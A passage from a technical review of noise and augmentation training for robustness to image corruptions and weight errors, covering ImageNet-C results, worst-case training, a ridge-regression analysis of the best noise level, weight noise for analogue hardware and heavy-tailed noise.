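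Putting Q in the same frequency band as P is not enough. Yin and colleagues perturbed low frequencies during training, but according to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), this did not improve robustness to low-frequency corruptions and lowered accuracy in fog. The likely reason is that random low-frequency changes destroy the statistics of natural images, whereas fog changes low frequencies in a particular way that leaves the scene recognisable.

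A similarity measure works better if it accounts for more than frequency. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) represents image changes as points in a feature space and computes the Minimal Sample Distance between the training augmentations and each test corruption. Smaller distances correlated strongly with better performance. A minimum is a natural way to measure coverage because a broad Q can cover a corruption even if only some of its draws resemble it.

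They also built new test corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of corrupted ImageNet photographs. Several recent augmentation methods did significantly worse on the new corruptions, so some of their robustness on ImageNet-C came from training on augmentations that resembled its corruptions.

The same problem arises between artificial and real perturbations. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) cites Taori and colleagues (2020), who observed that gains on synthetic shifts do not necessarily carry over to real ones. The paper also cites a counterexample from Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), in which robustness to synthetic blur helped with naturally blurred photographs.

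Image compression can introduce a perturbation that training doesn't cover. The images in ImageNet-C are JPEG files, and compressing a noisy image changes the noise. Ford and colleagues measured 57% accuracy under the most severe Gaussian noise when they added it in memory, and lower accuracy on the compressed files. A description of P should therefore include every step between the sensor and the model.

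### Transfer without an exact match

Other experiments show that Q can differ from P in its details and still work. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) scaled up random noise until a network misclassified the image. For a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the median length of the noise at that point was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise alone raised both medians by the same amount, to 74.8 and 74.9, so robustness to uniform noise improved as much as robustness to Gaussian noise.

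A likely reason is that each unit in the first layer adds up the noise from many pixels. When the contributions are independent, have finite variance, and none dominates, their sum is close to Gaussian whatever their individual distributions. The disturbance to the network is then much the same in both cases. This extends the result for linear models with squared loss, where only the covariance of the noise matters.

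It also makes the 2018 failure of robustness to transfer between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise more puzzling. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. At such strengths, a network may learn a trick that works against only one type of noise, such as ignoring pure black and white pixels.

Wang and colleagues tested a larger difference in shape between training and test noise on MNIST. They trained one network on Cauchy noise, which has a very heavy tail, and others on uniform noise, then tested all of them on uniform noise. The Cauchy-trained network performed decently. This result is the main support for their claim that robustness generalises across perturbation distributions, but it comes from a small network and simple images.

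Their advice on choosing Q is broader than their tests. They argue that an accurate model of P is usually unavailable, and that Q should reflect the kinds of perturbation the trainer cares about. They suggest a heavy-tailed distribution if large perturbations are a concern, and one built from invariances, such as rotation, if these are known. Most importantly, Q should place probability on every test perturbation of concern. They add that training with more variance than the test generally works well, but in their CIFAR-10 results, training at the same noise level as the test was best each time.

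### Tuned noise on ImageNet-C

Rusak and colleagues make the broadest case for simple noise. The ImageNet-C benchmark contains 15 corruptions at five severities each, including three kinds of noise and twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital damage. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. One model used the benchmark's five noise levels, from 0.08 to 0.38. Others each used a single level, and 0.5 worked best.

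The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over severities. The last two rows use noise that a second network learned to generate.

| Training | Clean | All 15 | Without noise types | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 29 | 27 | 46 | 39 |
| Gaussian, five test levels | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 67 | 33 | 45 | 41 |
| Gaussian, level 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 58 | 38 | 44 | 39 |
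| Learned, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 65 | 37 | 44 | 43 |
| Learned, neighbouring pixels correlated | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 65 | 36 | 44 | 41 |

Training on the exact test levels was best for Gaussian noise, at 67% against 58% for training on the stronger single level. The stronger single level was about two points better on the twelve corruptions that neither model had trained on. It beat standard training by 4.8 points on those twelve, so most of its ten-point gain on the full benchmark comes from the three noise types. Among the twelve, the gains were large for glass blur, coarse pixels and JPEG compression. Fog and contrast did not improve, as the frequency account predicts.

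Speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels, is a cleaner test of transfer because it is not among the 15 corruptions. Training on it raised accuracy to 46.4% on the full benchmark and from 29% to 55% on Gaussian noise. Matching the five Gaussian levels in training added another 12 points on Gaussian noise. So if you know only that a sensor produces some kind of pixel noise, training on a similar kind can give much of the benefit of an exact match.

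Earlier attempts at noise training had found smaller gains, or none. Rusak and colleagues report that Ford and colleagues used a different network, trained it from scratch, and added noise of varying strength to every image. Rusak and colleagues found that fine-tuning a trained model worked better than training from scratch. Such choices may explain the mixed results of noise training as much as the noise distribution does.

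### Learning the most damaging noise

Rusak and colleagues also let the distribution adapt to the classifier. A small network, the generator, turns Gaussian random numbers into noise one pixel at a time, so the noise at different pixels stays independent. Training alternates between adjusting the generator to raise the classifier's loss and adjusting the classifier to lower it. They rescale the noise to a fixed length, equal to that of Gaussian noise at level 0.5. Unlike worst-case training, which searches for the worst perturbation of each image, this method searches for the worst distribution of noise.

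The search matters because some distributions produce much more damaging perturbations than others at the same length. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified the median image at a length of about 16 under the learned noise, compared with 39 under Gaussian or uniform noise. Gaussian and uniform noise have similar effects, but some other kinds of independent noise behave differently.

Half of each training batch stays clean, 30% receives noise from the current generator, and 20% receives noise from earlier versions. Without the earlier versions, accuracy on the full benchmark fell from 51.1% to 48.9%, so the classifier apparently forgets noise it is no longer trained on. The procedure also periodically replaces the generator with a new one, which exposes the classifier to many different distributions.

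This variety seems to help even against ordinary noise. The median length of the Gaussian perturbation needed to cause an error was 136.7 after training on the learned noise and 74.8 after Gaussian training. On corruptions other than noise, however, the advantage was only 0.6 points. A simpler version, which drew noise at random from the learned distributions, came within half a point of the full procedure.

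Letting the generator correlate noise across 3×3-pixel patches raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, perhaps because such noise looks a little like snowflakes. But averaged over all twelve corruptions, accuracy was slightly lower than with independent noise.

### Worst-case training at a suitable radius

Worst-case training can be a poor choice when P is unknown, even though it requires no knowledge of P beyond a radius. Rusak and colleagues found that a published ResNet-50 trained this way scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below the standard model. Its accuracy in fog was 5.8%, compared with 45.8% for the standard model.

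Kireev and colleagues argue that such models used too large a radius. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with standard training reached about 74.6% accuracy. Worst-case training with the usual radius of 8/255 per pixel value gave 73.8%, and a radius of 1/255 gave 82.7%. A larger radius lowers accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet, with the noise level or radius tuned for each. The last row gives AugMix for comparison.

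| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case, limit per pixel value | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Worst-case, limit on total length | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
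| AugMix | 95.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 52.3 |

The best limit on total perturbation length for CIFAR-10 was 0.1, about a tenth of the typical length of the corruptions, so worst-case training gave robustness to changes far outside its allowed set. On ImageNet-100 the gain was less than one point, so the CIFAR-10 result may not hold for larger images. Kireev and colleagues chose the limits using the test corruptions, though they report the same results when choosing on separate ones. The Gaussian rows also have an advantage, because Gaussian noise is among the test corruptions. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian training lowered accuracy on weather and digital corruptions.

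The difference between the two Gaussian rows supports the calculation about noise lengths. Kireev and colleagues trained a network with noise of level 0.05 on every image and measured its loss at levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both sides, including towards clean images. The network had specialised in one strength of noise, because nearly all the noise at one level has the same length, and low average loss at that length does not ensure low loss at shorter ones. Leaving half the images clean largely fixed this. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet-100, though on ImageNet-100 accuracy on clean images fell by 2.6 points.

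Worst-case training did not specialise in this way, because its allowed set contains every perturbation up to the radius. Kireev and colleagues also tried worst-case perturbations of the activations in several layers, which takes little compute and limits how much a network's representation of an image can change. This raised accuracy under corruption to 84.1% on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% on ImageNet-100, slightly above the best worst-case results in the table.

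### Recent results and larger training sets

Newer work confirms that training with noise can also improve robustness to other kinds of change, though the gains are modest. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) add noise to all images for one epoch after every five clean epochs. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise added this way lowered the error on corruptions other than noise from 47.1% to 43.2%, and the error on clean images from 25.7% to 24.9%.

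They also tested ImageNet models on ImageNet-R, which contains altered renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Although pixel noise has little in common with these alterations, salt-and-pepper noise lowered a ResNet-50's error from 63.2% to 61.8%, and Gaussian noise lowered a vision transformer's error from 55.9% to 53.8%.

Wiemann and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 benefit more from salt-and-pepper noise, and transformers more from Gaussian noise. Convolutional networks tend to rely on small local details, which salt-and-pepper noise disrupts. If their conclusion is right, the best Q depends on the model as well as on P. However, their CIFAR-100 results do not quite fit, because a convolutional network had a lower error on corrupted images with Gaussian noise (47.5%) than with salt-and-pepper noise (49.3%). AugMix alone reduced that error from 52.6% to 36.9%,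 three times the reduction from Gaussian noise. AugMix transforms whole images, which evidently prepared the network for more of the benchmark than pixel noise did.

Images collected from across the web probably already include fog, blur and compressed files, so the perturbations a trainer adds are only part of what a model trained on them learns from. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Radford and colleagues in which pretraining on a very large set of captioned images substantially improved robustness to several shifts, including common corruptions. The noise experiments on CIFAR and ImageNet do not show how much added noise would still help such a model. It makes sense to test the model on the expected perturbations before adding any to its training data.

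### Adapting to what training did not cover

Some gaps in coverage can be reduced after training. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each channel of activations and divides by a standard deviation. At test time, the network normally uses averages of these statistics stored during training. A corruption such as fog shifts the activations, so the stored averages no longer match them.

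*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) recomputes the batch normalization statistics from 32 unlabelled test images, without retraining the network. This raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%, close to the 49.4% that Rusak and colleagues obtained by training on Gaussian noise. It also helped models already trained for robustness, raising AugMix from 48.3% to 56.7%.

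In these tests, all 32 images had the same corruption at the same severity. A car driving through steady rain could collect such a batch, as Benz and colleagues suggest for weather in general, but a service that receives single photographs from unrelated users would have to rely on the corruptions its training covered.

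## Setting the noise level: matched to the test or higher

After choosing the kinds of perturbation, the trainer has to decide how strong to make them. The natural default is to match the test distribution, P, because training on P minimises the average loss under P, which is what the test measures. With unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a known P, this gives the lowest average test loss the architecture allows.

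A higher noise level can therefore help only if one of those conditions fails. With limited data, a model can fit accidents of its training set, and extra noise may prevent some of this. The optimiser may reach a poor solution at one noise level and a better one at another. Or the trainer may not know how strong the test noise will be. (The argument also assumes that the test uses the training loss. A classifier trained on cross-entropy but judged on accuracy could do slightly better at some other level.)

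### Limited data in ridge regression

The following calculation for a linear model shows how a shortage of data raises the best noise level. It uses only standard ridge regression, but it is new and unpublished.

Suppose the correct output is w'x plus label noise of variance s². Each of the d inputs has mean 0 and variance 1, and the inputs are exactly uncorrelated in the n training examples. Adding noise of variance σ_Q² to each input during training acts as a ridge penalty on the trained weights ŵ, and the solution is

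ŵ = z / (1 + σ_Q²)

where z is the least-squares estimate that training without noise would give. It equals w plus a random error of variance s²/n in each weight. Training noise simply shrinks this estimate towards zero.

At test time, noise of variance σ_P² enters each input. The expected squared distance between the prediction ŵ'(x + δ) and the noise-free answer w'x is

excess risk = ‖ŵ − w‖² + σ_P²‖ŵ‖²

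Write c for the shrinkage factor 1/(1 + σ_Q²). Averaging over training sets gives

excess risk = ‖w‖² − 2c‖w‖² + c²(1 + σ_P²)(‖w‖² + ds²/n)

This is a parabola in c, and at its lowest point

1 + σ_Q² = (1 + σ_P²) · (1 + ds²/(n‖w‖²))

With unlimited data, the last factor is 1, so the best training variance equals the test variance. When data is limited and labels are noisy, the factor is larger than 1, so the best training variance is higher than the test variance, and some training noise helps even if the test inputs are clean.

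The table applies the formula to a model with d = 100, s² = 1, ‖w‖ = 1 and a test variance of 0.25.

| Training examples | Best training variance | Excess risk without noise | Matched noise | Best noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With 500 examples, matching the test noise lowers the risk by 0.14, and raising the variance from 0.25 to 0.50 lowers it by only another 0.03. The gap between matched and best noise is approximately proportional to 1/n² when the number of examples, n, is large, so doubling the data cuts it to about a quarter. With 100 examples, as many as there are weights, the gap is large, and matched training is no better than always predicting zero, which has a risk of 1.

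The training variance also doesn't have to be exact. With 500 examples, any value between 0.25 and 0.875 gives a lower risk than matching the test variance. At a variance of 2, the risk is back to 0.50, the same as without noise, and stronger noise raises it further.

Ordinary weight decay has the same effect here as extra training noise. Adding a penalty λ‖ŵ‖² changes the solution to z/(1 + σ_Q² + λ), so matched noise with λ = 0.25 gives the same model as noise of variance 0.50 without weight decay. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) derive the best ridge penalty for clean tests and randomly drawn Gaussian inputs. In the notation used here, it is ds²/(n‖w‖²), which agrees with the formula at σ_P = 0.

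Noise and weight decay are not exactly interchangeable in a neural network. But the linear case shows that a fair test of higher noise needs strong enough weight decay. If the weight decay is too weak, the extra noise may only be supplying regularisation that the trainer could have added in another way.

### Evidence for higher noise on the weights

Some of the clearest evidence for training above the test level comes from weight noise, which is used to prepare models for analogue chips. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* that training with noise stronger than the chip's expected errors works better than matching them, which is the usual advice.

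Their theoretical argument is a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on the loss on new data that holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. For small noise levels with σ_train above σ_test, it has the form

loss on new data at σ_test ≤ loss on training data at σ_train + h

The derivation has two steps. To second order, Gaussian noise of level σ on the weights raises the average loss by σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives. Near a minimum this sum is normally positive, so the loss on new data is lower at σ_test than at σ_train. A standard PAC-Bayes result then limits the loss on new data at σ_train by the loss on the training data at that level plus h, an allowance for overfitting. For k weights and n training examples,

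h = √{ [ (k/4) · log(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ_train²)) + smaller terms ] / (n − 1) }

As σ_train rises, the training loss goes up but h goes down. Intuitively, h falls because weights that still work after large random changes can't depend on a very precise fit to the training set. The sum of the training loss and h may therefore be lowest at some σ_train above σ_test.

This does not prove that stronger noise gives a better model, because the model with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest loss. The bound is also very loose for large networks. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. With noise a tenth the size of a typical weight, h is about 16, whereas guessing evenly among the classes gives a loss of 4.6. The right-hand side also does not include σ_test, so the bound is lowest at the same training level for every weaker test level.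 In the experiments, however, the best training level rose with the test level.

Those experiments are better evidence than the bound. Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise on the weights, redrawn for each batch. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, so a network could not make the noise relatively weaker by enlarging all its weights. The table gives the percentage test accuracy, averaged over three trained networks and, for the noisy tests, ten noise draws.

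| Training level | Clean test | Test level 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31 | 77.24 | 71.95 | 56.21 | 47.09 |
| 0.02 | 78.86 | 77.64 | 75.77 | 67.11 | 50.12 |
| 0.03 | 78.96 | 77.57 | 75.82 | 67.97 | 52.57 |
| 0.05 | 78.69 | 77.65 | 76.26 | 70.43 | 56.55 |
| 0.06 | 78.04 | 77.15 | 75.97 | 71.04 | 59.27 |
| 0.07 | 77.17 | 76.32 | 75.18 | 70.51 | 59.39 |
| 0.08 | 77.05 | 76.24 | 75.15 | 70.96 | 61.36 |

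At test level 0.07, training at the same level gave 59.39% accuracy and training at 0.08 gave 61.36%. Since 0.08 was the highest training level tested, the best level could be higher still. The two-point lead is smaller than the typical variation in accuracy between noise draws, which was nearly three points, so it would be good to repeat the comparison with more networks. At test level 0.02, there was no clear difference between training at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05.

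As in the ridge example, most of the benefit came from adding any suitable noise. At test level 0.07, training with matched noise gained 12 points over training without noise. But too much training noise reduced accuracy when the test noise was low or absent. Clean accuracy fell from 79.31% to 77.05% at the highest training level, and a network trained at 0.08 did worse at test level 0.02 than one trained without noise.

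Results on a second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, suggest that limited data is part of the reason. On images with noise level 0.05, a network trained at that level classified 78.8% of the training images correctly, but only 48.5% of the test images. A network trained at 0.08 reached 68.5% on the training images and 54.3% on the test images. One would expect this drop in training accuracy and rise in test accuracy if the extra noise reduced overfitting.

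It is unclear whether stronger weight decay at the matched level would have done as well, because Jacobson and colleagues used the same weight decay in all the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs. They also chose the training epoch with the highest noisy test accuracy, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. This choice probably helped the networks trained with weak noise most, because their noisy accuracy peaked early and then declined. With strong training noise, noisy accuracy kept rising until training converged. The choice of epoch is therefore unlikely to explain why the higher levels did better.

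They repeated part of the experiment with Laplace noise on the test weights. Training on Laplace rather than Gaussian noise made little difference. They conclude that stronger training noise was best at every test level, but their results do not support this at the strongest Laplace level, where matched training had the highest accuracy (68.27%) and they tried no stronger Laplace noise.

### Noise warm-up

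Strong weight noise can make a network harder to train. According to Jacobson and colleagues, it pushes the weights early on into flat regions of the loss, where gradients are small and training makes little progress. Their remedy is to start without noise and increase it gradually. In the version that worked best, the noise level at iteration t is

σ_t = σ_max · t/T   until iteration T, and σ_max afterwards

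This schedule is called quadratic because the variance rises with the square of t. On CIFAR-100, the best setting for test level 0.07 reached σ_max = 0.1 a little over halfway through training. Its accuracy was 65.27% (65.57% in another of the paper's tables), compared with 61.36% for the best constant level. The gain was smaller at weaker test noise, from 77.65% to 78.26% at level 0.02.

Part of the improvement came from the schedule. A warm-up to 0.08 reached 63.32%, two points more than constant noise of the same strength. The schedule also made a higher final level useful, though a final level of 0.12 reached only 62.50%. The gain from warm-up also depends on the network. At test level 0.07, warm-up raised a ResNet-50 from 64.87% to 69.35%, but a wider and shallower network only from 66.23% to 67.19%.

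On Tiny-ImageNet, warm-up to 0.08 raised accuracy at noise level 0.05 from 68.5% to 75.9% on training images and from 54.3% to 56.3% on test images. The better fit to the training data supports the idea that warm-up makes optimisation easier. However, the search over schedules for test level 0.07 did not include a warm-up to 0.07, so we can't tell from it how much of the advantage of higher noise over matched noise would remain once training works well at both levels.

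### Simulated hardware

Jacobson and colleagues also simulated two kinds of analogue memory. RRAM, which stores a weight as an electrical resistance, had errors about ten times as large as those of SONOS, a type of flash memory. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy in per cent, including results for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a form of worst-case training on the weights. SAM takes one step up the gradient to find a damaging change in the weights, then updates the network using the gradient at the changed weights.

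| Training | RRAM | SONOS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.61 | 79.31 |
| Weight noise 0.03 | 71.52 | 78.95 |
| Weight noise 0.05 | 73.96 | 78.69 |
| Weight noise 0.07 | 72.46 | 77.19 |
| Weight noise with warm-up | 74.33 | 78.89 |
| SAM, step length 0.3 | 68.07 | 80.28 |
| SAM with warm-up | 66.16 | 80.84 |

For the large RRAM errors, training with weight noise raised accuracy by about eight points, and a middle noise level worked best. For the small SONOS errors, every version of weight noise did worse than standard training, while SAM did better. If a chip's errors are this small, noise training may be unnecessary.

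The simulation tests whether the methods carry over to more realistic errors, but it does not directly compare matched noise with higher noise. The error on these chips depends on the stored weight's value, so no single Gaussian level in the table matches it.

### Cases where matching wins

In other experiments, matching the test noise gave the best results. Tahmassebpur and colleagues replaced each pixel in MNIST images with uniform noise, with probability p_train in training and p_test in testing, and varied the two probabilities independently. They trained 20 networks at each of 21 values of p_train. For each test level, the best p_train was close to p_test. The networks were small and trained on all 60,000 images, with new noise each time an image was used, which should have limited overfitting.

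Replacement noise also has a cost that additive noise on the same pixels does not have to the same degree, because it deletes the original value of a pixel altogether. At extreme levels, the network can only compare an image with class averages, and the theory of Tahmassebpur and colleagues describes how even this simple rule eventually fails. The signal-to-noise ratio of the network's output is proportional to

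(1 − p)² · d · m

where d is the number of pixels and m is the number of training images per class. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts the ratio to a quarter, so the trainer would need four times as many images to compensate. At p = 0.97, they confirmed the predicted dependence on the number of pixels and images. The class-average rule describes their networks well only above about p = 0.9. Below that, a network can still learn finer distinctions, which stronger training noise would remove.

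Sun and Wang (2023), in *Neural Network Analytic Continuation for Monte Carlo*, also found that it helps to match the training noise to the test noise, in this case for a physics problem. Monte Carlo simulations of a quantum system produce a noisy correlation curve, from which physicists want to recover the spectrum, the system's response at each frequency. Calculating the curve from the spectrum is easy, but the reverse, called analytic continuation, is difficult because a tiny error in the curve can produce a large one in the spectrum.

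The networks trained on at least 400,000 artificial pairs of curves and spectra, with Gaussian noise added to each of the 512 points of a curve. The table gives the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted spectra, averaged over at least ten training runs.

| Test level | Training level 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0137 | 0.0151 | 0.0181 | 0.0280 |
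| 0.001 | 0.0172 | 0.0164 | 0.0185 | 0.0280 |
| 0.003 | 0.045 | 0.0268 | 0.0217 | 0.0285 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.148 | 0.060 | 0.0350 |

Training at the test noise level was best in every row. Training data were plentiful, and Sun and Wang recommend generating more whenever signs of overfitting appear, so this is close to the case where the default argument applies. But because the levels are far apart, the results rule out a best training level three or ten times the test level, not one 20% higher.

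The image experiments of Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 have the same limitation. Matching the training noise to the test noise gave the best results there too, but the two noise radii they compared differ by a factor of about three. A step this large could also have hidden the benefit that Jacobson and colleagues found in training with more noise than the test. Their best training level was 0.05 for a test level of 0.03, and 0.06 for a test level of 0.05. But at a test level of 0.02, tripling the training level to 0.06 lowered accuracy from 77.64% to 77.15%.

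### When the test level is uncertain

Sun and Wang's table also shows that too little training noise can be much worse than too much. Training with noise 100 times too strong doubled the error when the test level was 0.0001, but training with noise 100 times too weak made the error nine times as large when the test level was 0.01.

They explain this by saying that a large training set with strong noise also contains examples with weak noise. But such examples are very unlikely with 512 independent noise values, because the length of the noise vector hardly varies between draws at a given level. A more likely reason is that a network trained on weak noise learns to use fine details of the curve, so strong noise changes its answer a lot, while one trained on strong noise relies on broader features that remain usable when the noise is weak.

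The ridge model has a milder version of the same asymmetry. With unlimited data, the cost of training at the wrong level is

(1 + σ_P²) · (c_Q − c_P)² · ‖w‖²

where c_Q and c_P are the shrinkage factors for the training and test levels. With ‖w‖ = 1, training without noise and testing at level 1 costs 0.50, while the reverse costs 0.25.

If the test level could fall anywhere in a range, this asymmetry favours training near the top of it. If Sun and Wang's four test levels are equally likely, the average error is 0.096 for training at 0.0001, 0.052 at 0.001, and about 0.030 at either 0.003 or 0.01. Training at 0.01 also has the smallest worst-case error, 0.035. A trainer who expects mostly weak noise would still do better with a lower level.

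Tahmassebpur and colleagues did a similar calculation on MNIST. For each p_train, they measured the area under the curve of accuracy against p_test, which is the average accuracy when every test corruption level from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The area was largest at a p_train of about 0.65, which they suggest as a compromise when the test corruption is unknown. This value depends on weighting all levels equally and on a dataset in which even the class averages distinguish most digits, so it is not a recommendation for other tasks.

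A compromise above the middle of the range can make sense because the harm from noise depends on its variance. In the ridge model, the average risk over several possible test levels depends only on their average variance. If the test level is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average variance is 0.41, so with unlimited data the best single training level is 0.64 rather than 0.5. A network flexible enough to recognise how noisy an input is may do better if a new level is drawn for each training example.

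### Cases where less noise or another mismatch wins

Training with less noise than the test can also work better. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, either without added noise or with the noise used in testing. The noise changed the probabilities of moving from one game state to another, which made some normally impossible moves possible. In several of these variants, the agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than those trained with it.

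The agents used two classical methods, Q-learning and SARSA, which store a separate value for every combination of game state and action. After each move, the agent adjusts that move's stored value towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of what follows. Bono and colleagues trained each agent for 1,000 games and averaged the results over 500 agents, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

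Bono and colleagues also found the effect with changes whose meaning is clearer. Agents trained against ghosts that moved randomly did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. The advantage of noise-free training tended to appear when both agents had explored much the same states and actions. When their exploration differed more, training in the test environment usually did better. The evidence for this link is somewhat unclear, because the paper reports a positive correlation between the difference in exploration and the reward gap, which would mean the opposite under its own definition of the gap.

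A likely explanation is that noise makes learning harder. In a noisy game, the same action can have different results, so the agent needs more experience to estimate its value. The agent trained without noise learns accurate values, but for a slightly different game. With enough experience and a suitably decreasing learning rate, Q-learning finds the best policy for the game it trains on, so an agent trained in the noisy game should eventually be at least as good. Bono and colleagues report results at convergence, but scores can level off before an agent has found the best policy. They caution that they tested only these games and that their conclusions may not extend to deep reinforcement learning.

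A mismatch can also help in supervised learning. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, introduced the dual distribution, the training distribution that gives the lowest error on a given test distribution. *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* (2020) summarises their work as showing that training on the dual distribution can give a lower error than training on the test distribution itself. The 2020 paper also cites a finding by Ben-David and colleagues that data from several sources can give a lower test error than data from any one of them, including the test source.

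Canatar and colleagues calculated such distributions for kernel regression, a method that also describes very wide neural networks. They kept the test distribution uniform over a set of handwritten 8s and 9s and searched for the best probabilities for sampling 30 training digits. The best distribution favoured typical-looking digits, close to the centre of their class, apparently because unusual ones are less useful when there are only 30 examples. The best distribution was flatter for larger training sets, and one chosen for a small sample could do worse than others when more data were available.

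Their linear model shows the same trade-off. Suppose the correct output depends on 60 independent directions of the input, but 99.5% of the squared weight lies in 40 of them. With no label noise and almost no ridge penalty, their formula gives these errors as a fraction of the output's variance.

| Training examples | Training inputs vary in all 60 directions | Vary in the main 40 only |
|---|---|---|
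| 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.005 |

Narrower training data let the model learn the important directions sooner. But once there are enough examples to learn all 60 directions, leaving out the 20 less important ones only does harm.

Limited data favours less variation in this example but more in the ridge calculation, because different things vary. The 60 directions here help determine the correct output, so the model has to learn something about each. In the ridge calculation, the variation is noise on the inputs, which leaves the correct output unchanged and acts as a penalty on the weights. A trainer with little data might therefore choose typical examples and still add strong noise to them.

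Canatar and colleagues point out that choosing the best training distribution this way requires knowing the exact test distribution. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) also objects that earlier work found benefits from mismatch only for certain fixed learning methods. These benefits may come from using a poor method rather than from the mismatch, and a better learner might do best on matched data. But the paper also proves that some classes of Boolean functions, which map a string of zeros and ones to yes or no, are learnable under some training distribution but not when the training distribution equals the test distribution.

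### What could explain the disagreement

Limited training data is the best-supported explanation for why the best training noise level is sometimes higher than the test level. It accounts for the result in the ridge model, and for the Tiny-ImageNet networks that fitted noisy training images worse but classified noisy test images better. It also fits the cases where training at the test level worked well, which used 400,000 artificial curves or small networks on MNIST. But none of these noise experiments varied the amount of training data while searching for the best noise level. If this explanation is right, the best level should move towards the test level as the training set grows.

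Where the noise is applied and what type it is may also matter. The clearest gains from training with more noise than at test time came from additive noise on weights, while the MNIST experiment replaced pixels. Stronger replacement noise removes more of each image, so exceeding the test level may do more harm than it does with additive noise. Testing this would require training the same network on the same data with both kinds of noise, at closely spaced levels.

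Noise can make optimisation easier or harder. The Pac-Man agents apparently learned better without noise, and image networks with strong weight noise trained better after a warm-up. In both cases, noise that would help at the end of training may hurt at the start. A noise level that looks too high when held constant may therefore work if it is introduced more gradually.

For a particular model, a trainer can largely settle the choice between matched and higher noise with a small experiment. This involves training models at the matched level and at about 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times that level, tuning the weight decay separately for each, and comparing them on separate validation data with realistic test noise. If tuning the weight decay removes the advantage of the higher levels, the extra noise was only making up for weak regularisation, and the matched level is the better choice because it usually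 reduces clean accuracy less.

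## Using heavy tails to prepare for large shifts

When the strength of the test noise is uncertain, one can train at a single compromise level or vary the level across training examples, with mostly moderate noise and occasionally very strong noise. Some heavy-tailed distributions produce this variation, but Gaussian noise at a fixed level does not, because in many dimensions nearly all of its draws have about the same length.

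The squared length of a Gaussian perturbation is a sum of d independent terms, so its relative variation, √(2/d), shrinks as d grows. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the length at σ = 0.25 is about 13.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

Much longer draws essentially never happen. A standard (Chernoff) bound gives, for k > 1,

P(‖δ‖ ≥ kσ√d) ≤ (k² e^(1−k²))^(d/2)

The probability of a draw at least 10% longer than usual is at most about 10⁻¹³, and the probability of one at least twice the usual length is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Even a very long training run on this noise almost certainly won't include a shift of twice the usual size.

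### A random level for each example

The multivariate Student-t distribution produces a much wider range of lengths. To sample it with 3 degrees of freedom, draw a vector Z of d standard normal numbers, then draw three more standard normal numbers and add up their squares to get W. The noise is

δ = σZ/√W

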